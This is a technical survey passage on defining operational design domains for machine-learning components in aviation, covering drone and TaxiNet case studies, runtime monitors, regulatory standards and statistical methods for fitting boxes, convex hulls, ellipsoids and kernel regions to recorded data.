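The German Aerospace Center tested a commercial drone carrying a camera and a network that detects people on a landing site. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, give its ODD:

- altitude from 20 to 50 m
- speed from 0 to 10 m/s
- pitch and roll angles from −10° to 10°

The team recorded the training images under these conditions. People would look too small from above 50 m and too large from below 20 m. With the camera pointing straight down, a person at 20 m appears 2.5 times as long as at 50 m. Torens and colleagues mention time of day and brightness as further properties but leave them out of the ODD.

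These ranges form a box with four dimensions, but the network receives an image with far more numbers than that. Turning the ODD into a set of images requires a function g that produces the image for given conditions c. The image also depends on many things that the ODD leaves out, such as where people stand, what they wear and how the light falls. If e stands for these and E for the variations allowed, then

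> D = {g(c, e) : c ∈ ODD, e ∈ E}.

The function g is a sensor model or a simulator. D can miss valid images because g renders something incorrectly or because E leaves something out, and it can contain impossible images for similar reasons.

The two temperature sensors provide a small example. Let the ODD have a single parameter, the true temperature t, from 0 to 1. The sensor model is

> x₁ = t + e₁, x₂ = t + e₂, with |e₁| ≤ 0.05 and |e₂| ≤ 0.05,

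with readings below 0 or above 1 set to the nearest limit. This produces exactly the diagonal strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1, on which the network's output N = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 0.1. Now suppose that each real sensor can be wrong by 0.06. The readings can then differ by 0.12, and so N can reach 0.12. The property N ≤ 0.1 is still proved for the modelled sensors but false for the real ones, although the temperature never left the ODD.

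One remedy is to widen D by the largest possible difference between modelled and real inputs. A thermometer's manufacturer may state such a limit, but a per-pixel limit for a camera would be nearly useless even if someone could establish it. If the simulator draws a shadow's edge one pixel too far to the left, the pixels along that edge change from light to dark. Allowing a change that large in every pixel would admit almost any image.

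### An aircraft that follows the centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental network from Boeing that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. It estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline using images from a camera on the right wing, and a controller steers according to this estimate. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, examined such a network with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulated environments for failures.

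They described the environment with parameters instead of pixels:

- time of day from 6 am to 6 pm
- six types of cloud, and rain in one third of the cases
- a starting position up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, anywhere along 2,000 m of runway
- a starting direction up to 30° to either side

The description also links two parameters by allowing rain with only three of the six cloud types. VerifAI picked combinations of values, and the flight simulator X-Plane turned them into images. The requirement applied to the aircraft's path rather than to individual images. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.

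On clear afternoons, the aircraft left the runway in most simulations, apparently because its own shadow confused the network. An earlier study had retrained TaxiNet on images from these conditions and removed the problem. The aircraft also tended to leave the runway near the markers 1,000 ft along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The environment description had no parameter for skid marks, so the network could fail even when every stated condition was within its range. Kaakai and colleagues would call these inputs novelties.

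VerifAI samples conditions, so these are test results and prove nothing about the conditions between the samples. A verifier would need X-Plane expressed as constraints, and a flight simulator is far too complicated for that. Some researchers replace the simulator with an image-generating neural network, which a verifier can analyse together with the network under test. The network tested with VerifAI was also trained on images from X-Plane. If the simulator draws shadows unrealistically, the error appears in both the training and the test images, and the experiment cannot reveal it.

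### Detecting an exit from the ODD

A runtime monitor checks each input, or the network's response to it, during operation. The inputs it lets through form its accept set, A. If A ⊆ D, the network acts only on inputs the proof covers, and a backup system or a person handles the rest.

For the takeoff model, the monitor can test the inequalities that define D, so A equals D. An ODD monitor for a camera network checks the operating conditions instead of the pixels. The drone's monitor would accept any image taken while altitude, speed and angles are in range, even with mud on the lens, so A lies within D only if D contains muddy images. Statistical detectors that examine the image itself can catch some of the images this monitor wrongly accepts.

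Torens and colleagues built a tool that converts an ODD into a monitor. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical model, and a script translates each limit into a condition in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. The engineer still has to match the ODD's parameters to the recorded data by hand. For instance, the ODD gives the drone's altitude in metres above the landing site, while the flight log records it in millimetres above sea level.

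The resulting monitor has alarm limits of 200 and 230 m, so the script must have used a ground elevation of 180 m above sea level. If the ground rises by 10 m along the route, a drone at 205 m is only 15 m above it and outside its ODD, but the monitor raises no alarm.

Some conditions are harder to measure than altitude. Torens and colleagues mention cloudiness and whether the surroundings are urban, which may require several sensors or outside data such as weather reports. They conclude that the network cannot be used safely if no sensor can determine one of the ODD's conditions, or if the sensor fails, because nobody can then tell whether the system is within its ODD. An ODD for a system in operation should therefore contain only conditions that the system can observe.

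### Learning a monitor from simulations

Engineers often do not know which conditions make a network fail. Torfah and colleagues therefore learned a monitor for TaxiNet from 500 simulated runs, in four steps:

1. They selected data that are available and reliable during operation. Time and weather qualify, while the camera images and the network's own output do not, because their reliability is what the monitor has to judge.
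2. They cut each run into short segments and labelled each one by what happened afterwards. A segment counted as safe if, after a delay of five time steps, the requirement held in at least eight of the next ten. The delay gives the backup controller time to act.
3. They allowed for identical segments with different labels, which a cautious developer can resolve by labelling all of them unsafe.
4. They fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the data, and weighted its errors so that it preferred a false alarm to a missed danger.

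The first monitor used only the time, the weather and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, but the aircraft still left the runway at the skid marks. The second monitor also used data on skid marks, and it used ten time steps at once. It switched to a stand-in for manual control after ten steps on a marked stretch, and back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed that stretch.

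The guarantee for such a monitor is statistical. With enough training data, the monitor is very likely to be right on most runs, provided real runs resemble the simulated ones. Torfah and colleagues also describe improving a monitor by simulating the system with and without it, collecting the false alarms and missed dangers, and adjusting the monitor to correct them. This can find errors within the simulated conditions, but the monitor still cannot account for any condition that the simulator or the selected data leave out.

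A learned monitor approximates the conditions in which the system works, which is close to what Weyns and Andersson mean by an ODD. It is useful for deciding when to hand over control. But it would be nearly circular to use the inputs it accepts as the precondition and then report that the network is safe on them.

### Requirements from standards and regulators

The main standard for describing a road vehicle's ODD is ISO 34503, published in August 2023. It provides a taxonomy of attributes for specifying the domain. Shakeri points out that these attributes describe the operational domain (OD) rather than the ODD, which depends on the particular vehicle and changes with its sensors. ISO 34503 also treats monitoring as essential, because an automated vehicle has to determine when to request that the driver take over or bring itself to a safe stop. Torens and colleagues adapted the standard's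 attributes to drones, with sections for the environment, static objects such as buildings, and moving objects such as other aircraft.

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) framework requires developers to define an ODD for the machine learning constituent. They must also define the OD of the whole system and a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system. The paper's 2025 preprint notes that EASA gives no further guidance on how to define these, and proposes its own method.

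EASA's requirements are not yet binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In the meantime, developers have used EASA's concept paper as guidance. EASA released a new issue of it in June 2026, extending it to reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

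The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing an aviation standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Kaakai and colleagues developed their method as one of the standard's foundations. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment. It will also exclude the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

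The two organisations originally aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and examples of its use are due in mid-2027.

When Kaakai and colleagues published their method in 2023, aviation standards had no process for checking that data cover a constituent's ODD. Kaakai and colleagues planned to develop one. Their method also assumes that engineers can name the parameters and their limits. If engineers cannot, they can derive the operating conditions from recorded data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes.

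## Boxes, convex hulls, ellipsoids and kernel regions fitted to data

Recorded inputs are isolated points, so engineers have to fit a shape to them to derive the claimed domain D. The shape determines which unrecorded inputs belong to D.

For N records x̂₁, …, x̂_N with n numbers each, the common choices are:

| Shape | An input x belongs if | Cost of checking one input | Form for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
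| Box | lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every input j | 2n comparisons | the bounds themselves |
| Convex hull | x = λ₁x̂₁ + … + λ_N x̂_N, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1 | a linear program with N unknowns | a linear layer in front of the network |
| Ellipsoid | (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ r² | about n² multiplications | a quadratic constraint, or a linear layer applied to a ball |
| Kernel region | α(x) ≥ ζ, where α combines the influence of all records | about Nn operations | an exponential constraint, or many small boxes |

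### Boxes from recorded extremes

Fitting a box takes one pass through the data. The lower bound lⱼ is the smallest recorded value of input j, and the upper bound uⱼ is the largest. Fairify, a fairness verifier, sets its column bounds from training data this way.

If 1,000 readings from the two temperature sensors are spread evenly over the valid strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1, each sensor's readings will run from about 0.002 to 0.998. The fitted box is then nearly the whole unit square, and 81% of it is invalid. More readings only bring the box closer to the full square.

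### Convex hulls and Courrieu's domain of validity

The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of the records, with non-negative weights λᵢ that add up to 1. The hull of the same 1,000 readings covers all but about 2% of the strip's area on average. It contains no invalid points, because the strip is convex and so any weighted average of valid readings is valid. The property N ≤ 0.1 holds throughout the hull, and a counterexample there to any stricter property would be a real fault.

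Courrieu proposed the hull of the training points as a network's "domain of validity" in 1994. He measured how far a new input y lies outside it by what he called its exteriority:

> E(y) = the minimum of ‖λ₁x̂₁ + … + λ_N x̂_N − y‖ over all permitted weights.

For the two sensors, the exteriority of (1, 0) is 0.64, its distance to the valid point (0.55, 0.45). *A Relaxation Algorithm for Estimating the Domain of Validity* (Pelillo, 1996) reports that networks in Courrieu's experiments typically made larger errors on inputs with greater exteriority, though low exteriority did not guarantee a correct answer.

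A point's exteriority is zero if and only if the point is in the convex hull, so computing it also tests membership. The minimization is convex, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Pelillo's method took a median of 81 steps for test points in and around a square.

Courrieu also used exteriority to find the corners of the hull. A record is a corner if it lies outside the hull of all the others. Discarding the records that are not corners leaves the hull unchanged. About 20 of the 1,000 sensor readings would remain after this step.

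None of this requires the inequalities that describe the hull's faces. The computation needed to find an explicit hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, according to *Deephull Fast Convex Hull Approximation in High Dimensions*. That paper instead trains a network to separate real data from generated samples. The network's structure makes its decision boundary a polytope, which approximates the hull. The network is piecewise linear, so one could attach it to the network under test as an extra output. But D would then be the approximation, which may exclude some of the records.

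### A hull as the first layer

The weights also give a direct way to use a hull in a verifier. A linear layer x = Xλ, where the columns of the matrix X are the records, goes in front of the network. The verifier then searches over the weights λ instead of the inputs.

It must also enforce the rule that the weights add up to 1. If a verifier accepts only a box and lets each weight run from 0 to 1, the six corners of the sensor strip alone would allow a reading of 3. Eliminating one weight turns the equation into an inequality:

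> x = x̂₁ + λ₂(x̂₂ − x̂₁) + … + λ_N(x̂_N − x̂₁), with λ₂ + … + λ_N ≤ 1.

The remaining weights form the kind of simplex for which Singh and colleagues derived tight bounds in their work on recipes.

In the network's first layer, the bounds are exact and quick to compute, because a linear function reaches its maximum over a hull at one of the records. At the six corners of the strip, x₁ − x₂ is 0, 0.1 or −0.1, so its maximum over the hull is 0.1, and therefore N ≤ 0.1. In deeper layers, the verifier still has to approximate or split cases.

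### Hulls as trust regions

Operations researchers met a similar problem when searching for the input that gives a trained model its best output. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that predicts critics' scores for wine. The input with the highest predicted score combined high acidity with high pH, although the two move in opposite directions in the data. A verifier that searches a box for the worst output can likewise arrive at combinations of inputs that conflict with the pattern in the data.

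The usual remedy is a trust region, a set around the data that the search must stay within. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) use the convex hull of the data in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, an idea they credit to Biggs and colleagues. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) also uses the hull, recomputing it from the current data each time it retrains its model during the search.

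The number of weights grows with the number of records. Maragno and colleagues' food-aid planning example had 121,589 sample food baskets with 25 ingredients each. Their algorithm starts with a few records and adds corners of the hull until the solution stops improving, and its running time barely depends on the size of the dataset. A verifier could use this method only with care, because although dropping records inside the hull is harmless, a proof that leaves out a corner covers a smaller domain.

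The hull can also be too small. In standard image collections, most test images lie well outside the hull of the training images, according to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*. Maragno and colleagues therefore offer an enlarged hull that also admits points up to a distance ε away:

> x + s = λ₁x̂₁ + … + λ_N x̂_N, with ‖s‖ ≤ ε.

If the norm limits each coordinate separately, s lies in a box and the constraint remains linear. But if the hull already fills the sensor strip, even a tiny ε makes N ≤ 0.1 fail, because any widening of the strip does.

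### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid takes far fewer numbers to specify than a convex hull. Its centre μ is the mean of the records, and its shape comes from their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), measures how far x is from the centre relative to the spread of the data in that direction. *A new approach to determine the neural network's domain of validity* (Schultz and Krebs, 1999) proposed a method based on ellipses, on the grounds that networks extrapolate badly.

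*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) gives two ways to choose the radius r so that the ellipsoid contains an n-dimensional input with probability at least p. If the data follow a normal distribution, r² is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, which is 5.99 for n = 2 and p = 0.95. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives r² = n/(1 − p), which is 40 for the same n and p.

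For sensor readings spread evenly over the strip, the ellipse with r² = 5.99 happens to contain all of V, although the data are not normally distributed. About 35% of the ellipse's area is invalid, compared with 81% for the box. The maximum of x₁ − x₂ over the ellipse is 0.14, at (0.57, 0.43), so N ≤ 0.2 is provable but N ≤ 0.1 is not. With r² = 40, the maximum is 0.36, and both properties fail.

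Fazlyab and colleagues use the ellipsoid directly as a constraint in verification. The output y of a ReLU unit with input z satisfies y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = yz. These conditions are linear or quadratic, and the ellipsoid is defined by a quadratic inequality, so a semidefinite program (an optimization over matrices) can combine them. The program returns a second ellipsoid that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first, but it may also contain points the network cannot produce.

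Another option is to factor the covariance matrix as Σ = LLᵀ and put the linear layer x = μ + rLz in front of the network. The new input z ranges over a ball of radius 1, which suits verifiers that accept Euclidean balls.

The covariance matrix has no inverse if some combination of inputs never varies in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an alternative that uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, then limits how far an input may lie from them. For the two sensors, the main direction is the diagonal, and the constraint becomes a limit on |x₁ − x₂|. Together with the range of each sensor, this limit has exactly the form of V.

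### Faulty records

Suppose one sensor drops out briefly and the log gains the reading (1, 0). The fitted box hardly changes, because it already covered almost the full square. The hull more than triples in area, from about 0.19 to 0.595, and N now reaches 1 on it. On the ellipse with r² = 5.99, the largest difference grows only from 0.14 to 0.16, because one record among 1,001 has little effect on the covariance.

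The ellipsoid can therefore help clean the data before a hull is fitted. Shi and colleagues mention the common practice of labelling a record an outlier if its squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds a chi-squared limit. For two inputs, a strict limit is 13.8, and the faulty reading's squared distance is about 236.

The simplest way to trim a box is to ignore the most extreme values of each input. This can exclude many records, because a record falls outside the box if any one of its inputs is extreme. For example, ignoring 0.1% of the values at each end of 100 independent inputs excludes about 18% of records. Trimming also doesn't distinguish faulty records from rare but genuine ones.

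### Clusters and rings

A convex set cannot have gaps. Suppose a network takes two temperature readings as input and runs only when the temperature is steady, near either 0.1 or 0.9. The inputs then cluster near (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), but their convex hull also includes points between the clusters, such as (0.5, 0.5), which never occurs.

Maragno and colleagues divide the records into clusters and fit a convex hull to each. A verifier can check the hulls one at a time, or a mixed-integer solver can treat them together using a binary variable uₖ for each cluster k. The weights on the records in cluster k sum to uₖ, and exactly one uₖ is 1.

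Valid states that form a ring are harder to fit with a convex hull. The pendulum's inputs cos θ and sin θ lie on a circle, so the hull of recorded states is a polygon whose interior contains only impossible states. The hull also excludes every valid state that was not recorded, because the polygon touches the circle only at recorded states. Both problems remain however many states are recorded. With 100 evenly spaced records, widening the hull by 0.0005 would bring in the whole circle, but the hull would still contain the impossible states inside it.

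Dividing the circle into 12 arcs and fitting a hull to each removes most of the interior. The hulls fill less than 5% of the disc, and none of their points lies more than 0.035 inside the circle. They still need the slight widening, and neighbouring arcs have to share their end records, or the states between them will belong to no hull. Standard clustering methods assign each record to only one cluster, so the shared records would have to be added afterwards.

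### Trust regions compared

Shi and colleagues compared several shapes on 210 optimization problems with known answers. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on noisy data from seven test functions, and then searched each model for its lowest output. The score was the share of the gap to the true optimum that a trust region closed, compared with a search over the whole box:

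| Trust region | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 62.1% |
| Distance to the nearest record | 58.2% |
| Ellipsoid | 46.2% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% |
| Principal components | 21.3% |

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen input. Isolating an outlier usually takes fewer splits than isolating a typical point, so the trust region consists of the points that take many splits to isolate. This region is a union of boxes, which a mixed-integer solver can represent exactly.

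The training data came from normal distributions, with no gaps for a hull to fill. The hull probably did poorly because it extends to the most extreme records, where data are sparse and the model is inaccurate. But this comparison does not penalise a region for excluding valid inputs, as long as good solutions remain inside. For a precondition, excluding valid inputs is more dangerous than including invalid ones, so the ranking may not carry over to verification.

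The one-class support vector machine places a Gaussian bump on each selected record and accepts an input if the weighted sum of the bumps is high enough. The accepted region can therefore have holes and separate parts, even if the data are not clustered first.

### The kernel construction

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen and colleagues use similar bumps to derive an ODD from records. They wanted a procedure that gives the same region whenever someone repeats it on the same records, in whatever order, since this would support certification. Each record x̂ᵢ has its own bump, or kernel, and a formula combines all the kernels into an affinity between 0 and 1:

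> αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − x̂ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − x̂ᵢ))
>
> α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

The region consists of all inputs with α(x) ≥ ζ. Each kernel contributes 0.61 at the midpoint between two records that are two kernel widths apart, and together they give α(x) = 0.85. The midpoint is therefore in the region if ζ is 0.5, but not if ζ is 0.9.

Their tool, autoSAFE, works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the valid records.
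2. Merge records that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve. Otherwise, repeated measurements of one state would distort the kernel widths.
3. Compute the median distance d from a record to its nearest neighbour. The kernel of record i then gets the variance (sd)² exp(−dᵢₖ/d) along input k, where dᵢₖ is the distance to its nearest neighbour along that input and s = √(ln N). A tiny lower limit keeps the variance from vanishing.
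4. Shrink kernels that reach points known to be invalid.
5. Choose ζ from the records set aside in step 1, so that a future valid input falls outside the region with no more than a chosen probability.

With 1,000 records, s is 2.6, so a kernel among closely spaced records is wide enough to cover the gaps between them. An isolated record gets a much narrower kernel and adds little to the region, which limits the error if the record is faulty.

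For step 4, the user sets a maximum affinity ξ for invalid points. The tool finds the invalid point with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats until every invalid point is at or below ξ. Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always terminates. In 72 test configurations, it excluded at most 5.0% of the held-out valid points that the region had contained. Counterexamples that an expert has rejected as off-domain would be a natural source of invalid points, though excluding them changes the region only around those points.

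The widths have to shrink as data accumulate. With fixed widths, the edge of a test region moved from 1.0 to 3.4 units beyond the true boundary as records were added, while the calibrated version came within 0.1 units. The paper also proves that the calibrated region converges to the true one in volume if the records are spread evenly over it. A hull has this guarantee only if the true region is convex.

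### Results in two dimensions

The first tests used 1,000 records from regions with known boundaries. The score is the area that the fitted and true regions share, divided by the area that they cover together:

| True region | autoSAFE | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana-shaped band | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull does well on the ring because the hole is small, one sixteenth of the surrounding disc. But its errors lie deeper in the invalid region, at an average distance of 0.358 from the true boundary compared with 0.144 for autoSAFE. The two discs are a weak test of hulls in general because a single hull could not exceed 0.50 even with unlimited data, while a separate hull for each disc would fit almost perfectly.

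A further test used a diagonal band equivalent to the two-sensor strip with a permitted difference of 0.06 instead of 0.1. With 1,000 records, autoSAFE scored 0.808, while a hull would reach about 0.98. The kernels fit a narrow diagonal band poorly because they can stretch only along the axes, and the hull's main weakness does not arise when V is convex.

### Results for collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues then applied the method to VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises climbs and descents. They excluded the part of its domain where the aircraft differ in altitude by at most 300 ft and are at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They fitted the regions to a sample of 20,000 of the remaining records and measured how many held-out points from the excluded part each region wrongly accepted.

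The convex hull accepted 54.7% of the test points from the excluded part of the domain, because valid records lie on both sides of that part and a convex set must include the space between them. The kernel region accepted 4.2%. This rate fell to 0.55% after the tool also used the removed records as known invalid points, which took 4,389 adjustments but changed only 235 of the 20,000 kernels. The invalid points came from the same part of the domain as the test points, so the result does not measure how well the method excludes an invalid area that nobody has sampled.

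On the full domain, the kernel region excluded many more valid points than it should have. Even with the lowest positive threshold, it contained only 63.3% of the test points in the known VCAS domain and 65.5% of those in the known domain of HCAS, the system that advises turns. With the threshold that step 5 produces for a 10% limit on exclusions, these shares fell to 59.2% and 46.1%. At least 99% of the points it accepted were valid.

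The known domain in both cases is a range for each quantity and a list of previous advisories. A box fitted to the extremes would have recovered it almost exactly, provided the records reach its limits. Christensen and colleagues explain that large parts of the domain contain no recorded states. The kernel region excludes those parts, and the data can't show whether that is correct. It is correct if states there never occur in flight, but if they are only missing from the log, a proof over the kernel region omits valid inputs.

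For HCAS, the kernels also treat headings just either side of ±180° as far apart, although they are nearly the same.

### Results in five dimensions

The method performed worst on a synthetic region in five dimensions. With 1,000 records and ζ = 0.5, it accepted 86.4% of the invalid test points. The fitted and true regions shared less than 3% of their combined volume, which means the fitted region was more than 30 times as large as the true one. In higher dimensions, many more records lie within a few times the typical gap between records from any point, and their small contributions add up to a high affinity even outside the true region.

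Narrowing the kernels from s = 2.6 to s = 0.75 raised the score substantially, to 0.645, but Christensen and colleagues have no general rule for choosing s in higher dimensions. Their calibrated threshold also avoids the worst of the problem, since the useful values of ζ in this test were very close to 1. Across three test regions, including this one, the calibrated version excluded at least 93.6% of invalid points. In a large space, the few percent it fails to exclude can still fill more volume than the valid region.

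### Could a verifier use a kernel region?

The condition α(x) ≥ ζ contains exponentials, while VNN-LIB constraints consist of sums and products. One could compute the affinity as an extra output, as in the SAT ReLU benchmark, but the verifier would then need good bounds for thousands of exponentials.

Shi and colleagues gave BARON, a solver for nonlinear problems, the constraint from their one-class support vector machine together with small networks of at most 20 hidden units. They also wrote a faster heuristic that often finds good solutions but doesn't prove them optimal. In verification, such a heuristic could find counterexamples but could not prove that none exist.

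A simpler approach is to enclose the region in ellipsoids. If α(x) ≥ ζ, at least one kernel must have a value of at least 1 − (1 − ζ)^(1/N) at x, by an inequality that Christensen and colleagues use in one of their proofs. With 1,000 records and ζ = 0.5, every point of the region lies within 3.8 kernel widths of some record. The kernels align with the axes, so a box around each record encloses its ellipsoid, and a proof over all these boxes covers the kernel region. But the boxes can be much larger than the region, because only points within 1.2 widths of a record are guaranteed to belong to it.

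Splitting the input space gives a tighter result. For any small box, the point nearest to each record is easy to find, and the affinities at these points give an upper bound on α throughout the box. If the bound is below ζ, the verifier can discard the box. It then has to prove the property only on the remaining boxes, which it can split further if a proof fails near the edge.

For VCAS, dividing each of the three continuous inputs into 50 intervals gives about 1.1 million boxes across the nine previous advisories. Computing all the bounds would take about six minutes at the speed Christensen and colleagues measured for affinity queries in a five-dimensional test. This number of boxes is manageable, since Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS used far more cells. The text classifiers that Casadio and colleagues verified have 30 inputs, and dividing those the same way would give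 50³⁰ boxes.

The aircraft would also have to check in flight that each input belongs to the region. To save time, a monitor could use only the kernels of the nearest records. With 600,000 records in the five-dimensional test, using the nearest 512 kernels halved the running time and changed 3.2% of the decisions. Leaving out kernels can only lower the affinity, so every changed decision rejects an input that the full calculation would accept. The proof therefore still covers every input the monitor accepts.

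## How much of the input distribution a fitted set covers

A set fitted to records usually leaves out some valid inputs, and the records cannot show which ones. But if the records and the operating inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, the records give a lower bound on coverage, the probability that an operating input lies in the claimed domain D. This bound requires no other knowledge of the distribution.

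### Counting the records that fix a box

Take N records with n coordinates each, and mix in the next input, which makes N + 1 points. The new input falls outside the bounding box of the others only if it has the lowest or the highest value in some coordinate, with no tie. Each coordinate has at most one such lowest point and one such highest point, so at most 2n of the N + 1 points qualify. Each point is equally likely to be the one that came last, so

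> P(next input falls outside the box) ≤ 2n / (N + 1).

For a network with five inputs and 10,000 records, this is 10/10,001, or 0.1%. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, it is 1,568/60,001, or 2.6%. Brightness cannot go below 0, so every lower bound can be set to 0, which leaves only the 784 upper bounds to estimate and halves the figure to 1.3%.

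For a network with five inputs, showing that the fitted set misses at most one billionth of the input distribution would take about 10 billion independent records.

### Allowing for an unlucky sample

The 0.1% is an average over all possible samples of 10,000 records. If a particular sample happens to lack extreme values, its box will miss more of the input distribution.

Scenario optimization deals with this problem. It solves an optimization problem whose constraints come from random samples, and bounds the probability that a new sample will violate the solution. Finding the smallest box fits this description: the unknowns are the 2n bounds, and each record adds the constraint that it must lie between them. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a result that gives, for a box,

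> P(the box misses more than ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to 2n − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i records out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than 2n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

Campi and Garatti computed sample sizes for ten unknowns, the number in a box with five inputs. A box fitted to 2,942 records misses more than 1% of the input distribution in at most one sample in 100,000. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 29,513 records. With 10,000 records, the formula gives a limit of about 0.3%, three times the bound on the average missed share. For the MNIST box, the limit is about 2.9%, barely above the 2.6% for the average, because the missed share varies proportionally less between samples when many records determine the box.

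The theorem also covers other shapes found by solving a convex problem. The smallest disc around points in a plane has three unknowns, and 1,650 points are enough for it to contain 99% of the distribution at the same confidence.

Discarding suspect records weakens the bound by an amount that depends on how the engineer chooses them. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) analyses removal in rounds, where each round takes out all the records that fix the current solution. After r removals, the average missed share of a box is at most (r + 2n)/(N + 1). With five inputs and 10,000 records, one round raises this bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the engineer removes ten records by some other rule, the general formula multiplies the bound on the average by 92,378, which makes it useless. The high-confidence bound remains useful, at about 0.6%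 instead of 0.3%. The engineer has to fix the number of removals before seeing the data.

### Calibrating a threshold for any score

Counting does not work for an ellipsoid built from a mean and a covariance matrix, or for a kernel region, because every record affects their shape. Split-conformal calibration works for both. It needs a score s(x) that is higher for more unusual inputs, such as the Mahalanobis distance for an ellipsoid. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure for predictions, and it works in the same way for inputs alone:

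1. Fit the score to one part of the records.
2. Compute the scores of the other m records.
3. Choose the share a of inputs that D may miss, and let q be the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (1 − a)(m + 1) rounded up.
4. Let D contain every x with s(x) ≤ q.

The next input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores, so it exceeds q with probability at most a. With 999 held-out records and a = 1%, q is the 990th score. The guarantee holds even for a badly chosen score, though D may then be much larger than necessary. The held-out records must not be used to fit the score. For example, if the score is the distance from a convex hull, every record used to build the hull scores zero, so computing q from those records would always give q = 0.

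This guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. O'Sullivan and colleagues treat choosing q as a scenario problem with one unknown and obtain the exact distribution of the share of inputs that the set misses. When q is the 990th of 999 scores, this share exceeds 1% for 46% of calibration samples and 1.5% for about 7% of them. Using the 995th score instead keeps it below 1% with 97% confidence. Statisticians call a set with this stronger guarantee a tolerance region, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces the idea to the 1940s.

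A domain that does not come from data, such as an ACAS Xu property box or a list of rules, needs no calibration. Counting how many fresh records fall outside it is enough to estimate its coverage. If none of 3,000 do, then at most 0.1% of the input distribution lies outside the domain, with 95% confidence.

### The corners of a convex hull

For a convex hull, counting gives an exact answer. The new input lies outside the hull of the N records exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all N + 1 points. Therefore

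> P(next input falls outside the hull) = (expected number of corners among N + 1 points) / (N + 1).

Efron published this identity in 1965 for points drawn uniformly at random from a convex body. Buchta notes in *An Identity Relating Moments of Functionals of Convex Hulls* that the reasoning extends to any distribution in which no single point has positive probability.

For the two temperature sensors, a hull of 1,000 readings has about 20 corners, which is why, by the identity, it misses 2% of the valid strip. The bounding box misses at most 0.4% of future readings, but most of its area is invalid.

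Extra data improves the coverage of a convex hull less than that of a box. Ten times as many records cut the bound on the share a box misses to a tenth, whatever the number of inputs. For N points spread evenly over a smooth convex body in n dimensions, Buchta cites a result that the number of corners of the hull eventually grows like N^((n−1)/(n+1)). The share the hull misses then shrinks like N^(−2/(n+1)), so ten times the data divides it by 4.6 in two dimensions, 2.2 in five and 1.16 in thirty.

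### Why hulls fail in high dimensions

A point is outside a hull if it lies further out than every record in at least one direction, but it is outside a box only if this happens along one of the n axes. In a high-dimensional space, a new point nearly always lies further out than every record in some direction, so it nearly always falls outside the hull.

A short argument shows the scale of the problem. Take N points in a ball of radius 1 around the origin. If y is a weighted average of them, then at least one of the points, x, satisfies x·y ≥ y·y. This places y inside the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to x. N such balls therefore cover the hull, and each has a radius of at most ½, so

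> volume of hull / volume of ball ≤ N / 2ⁿ.

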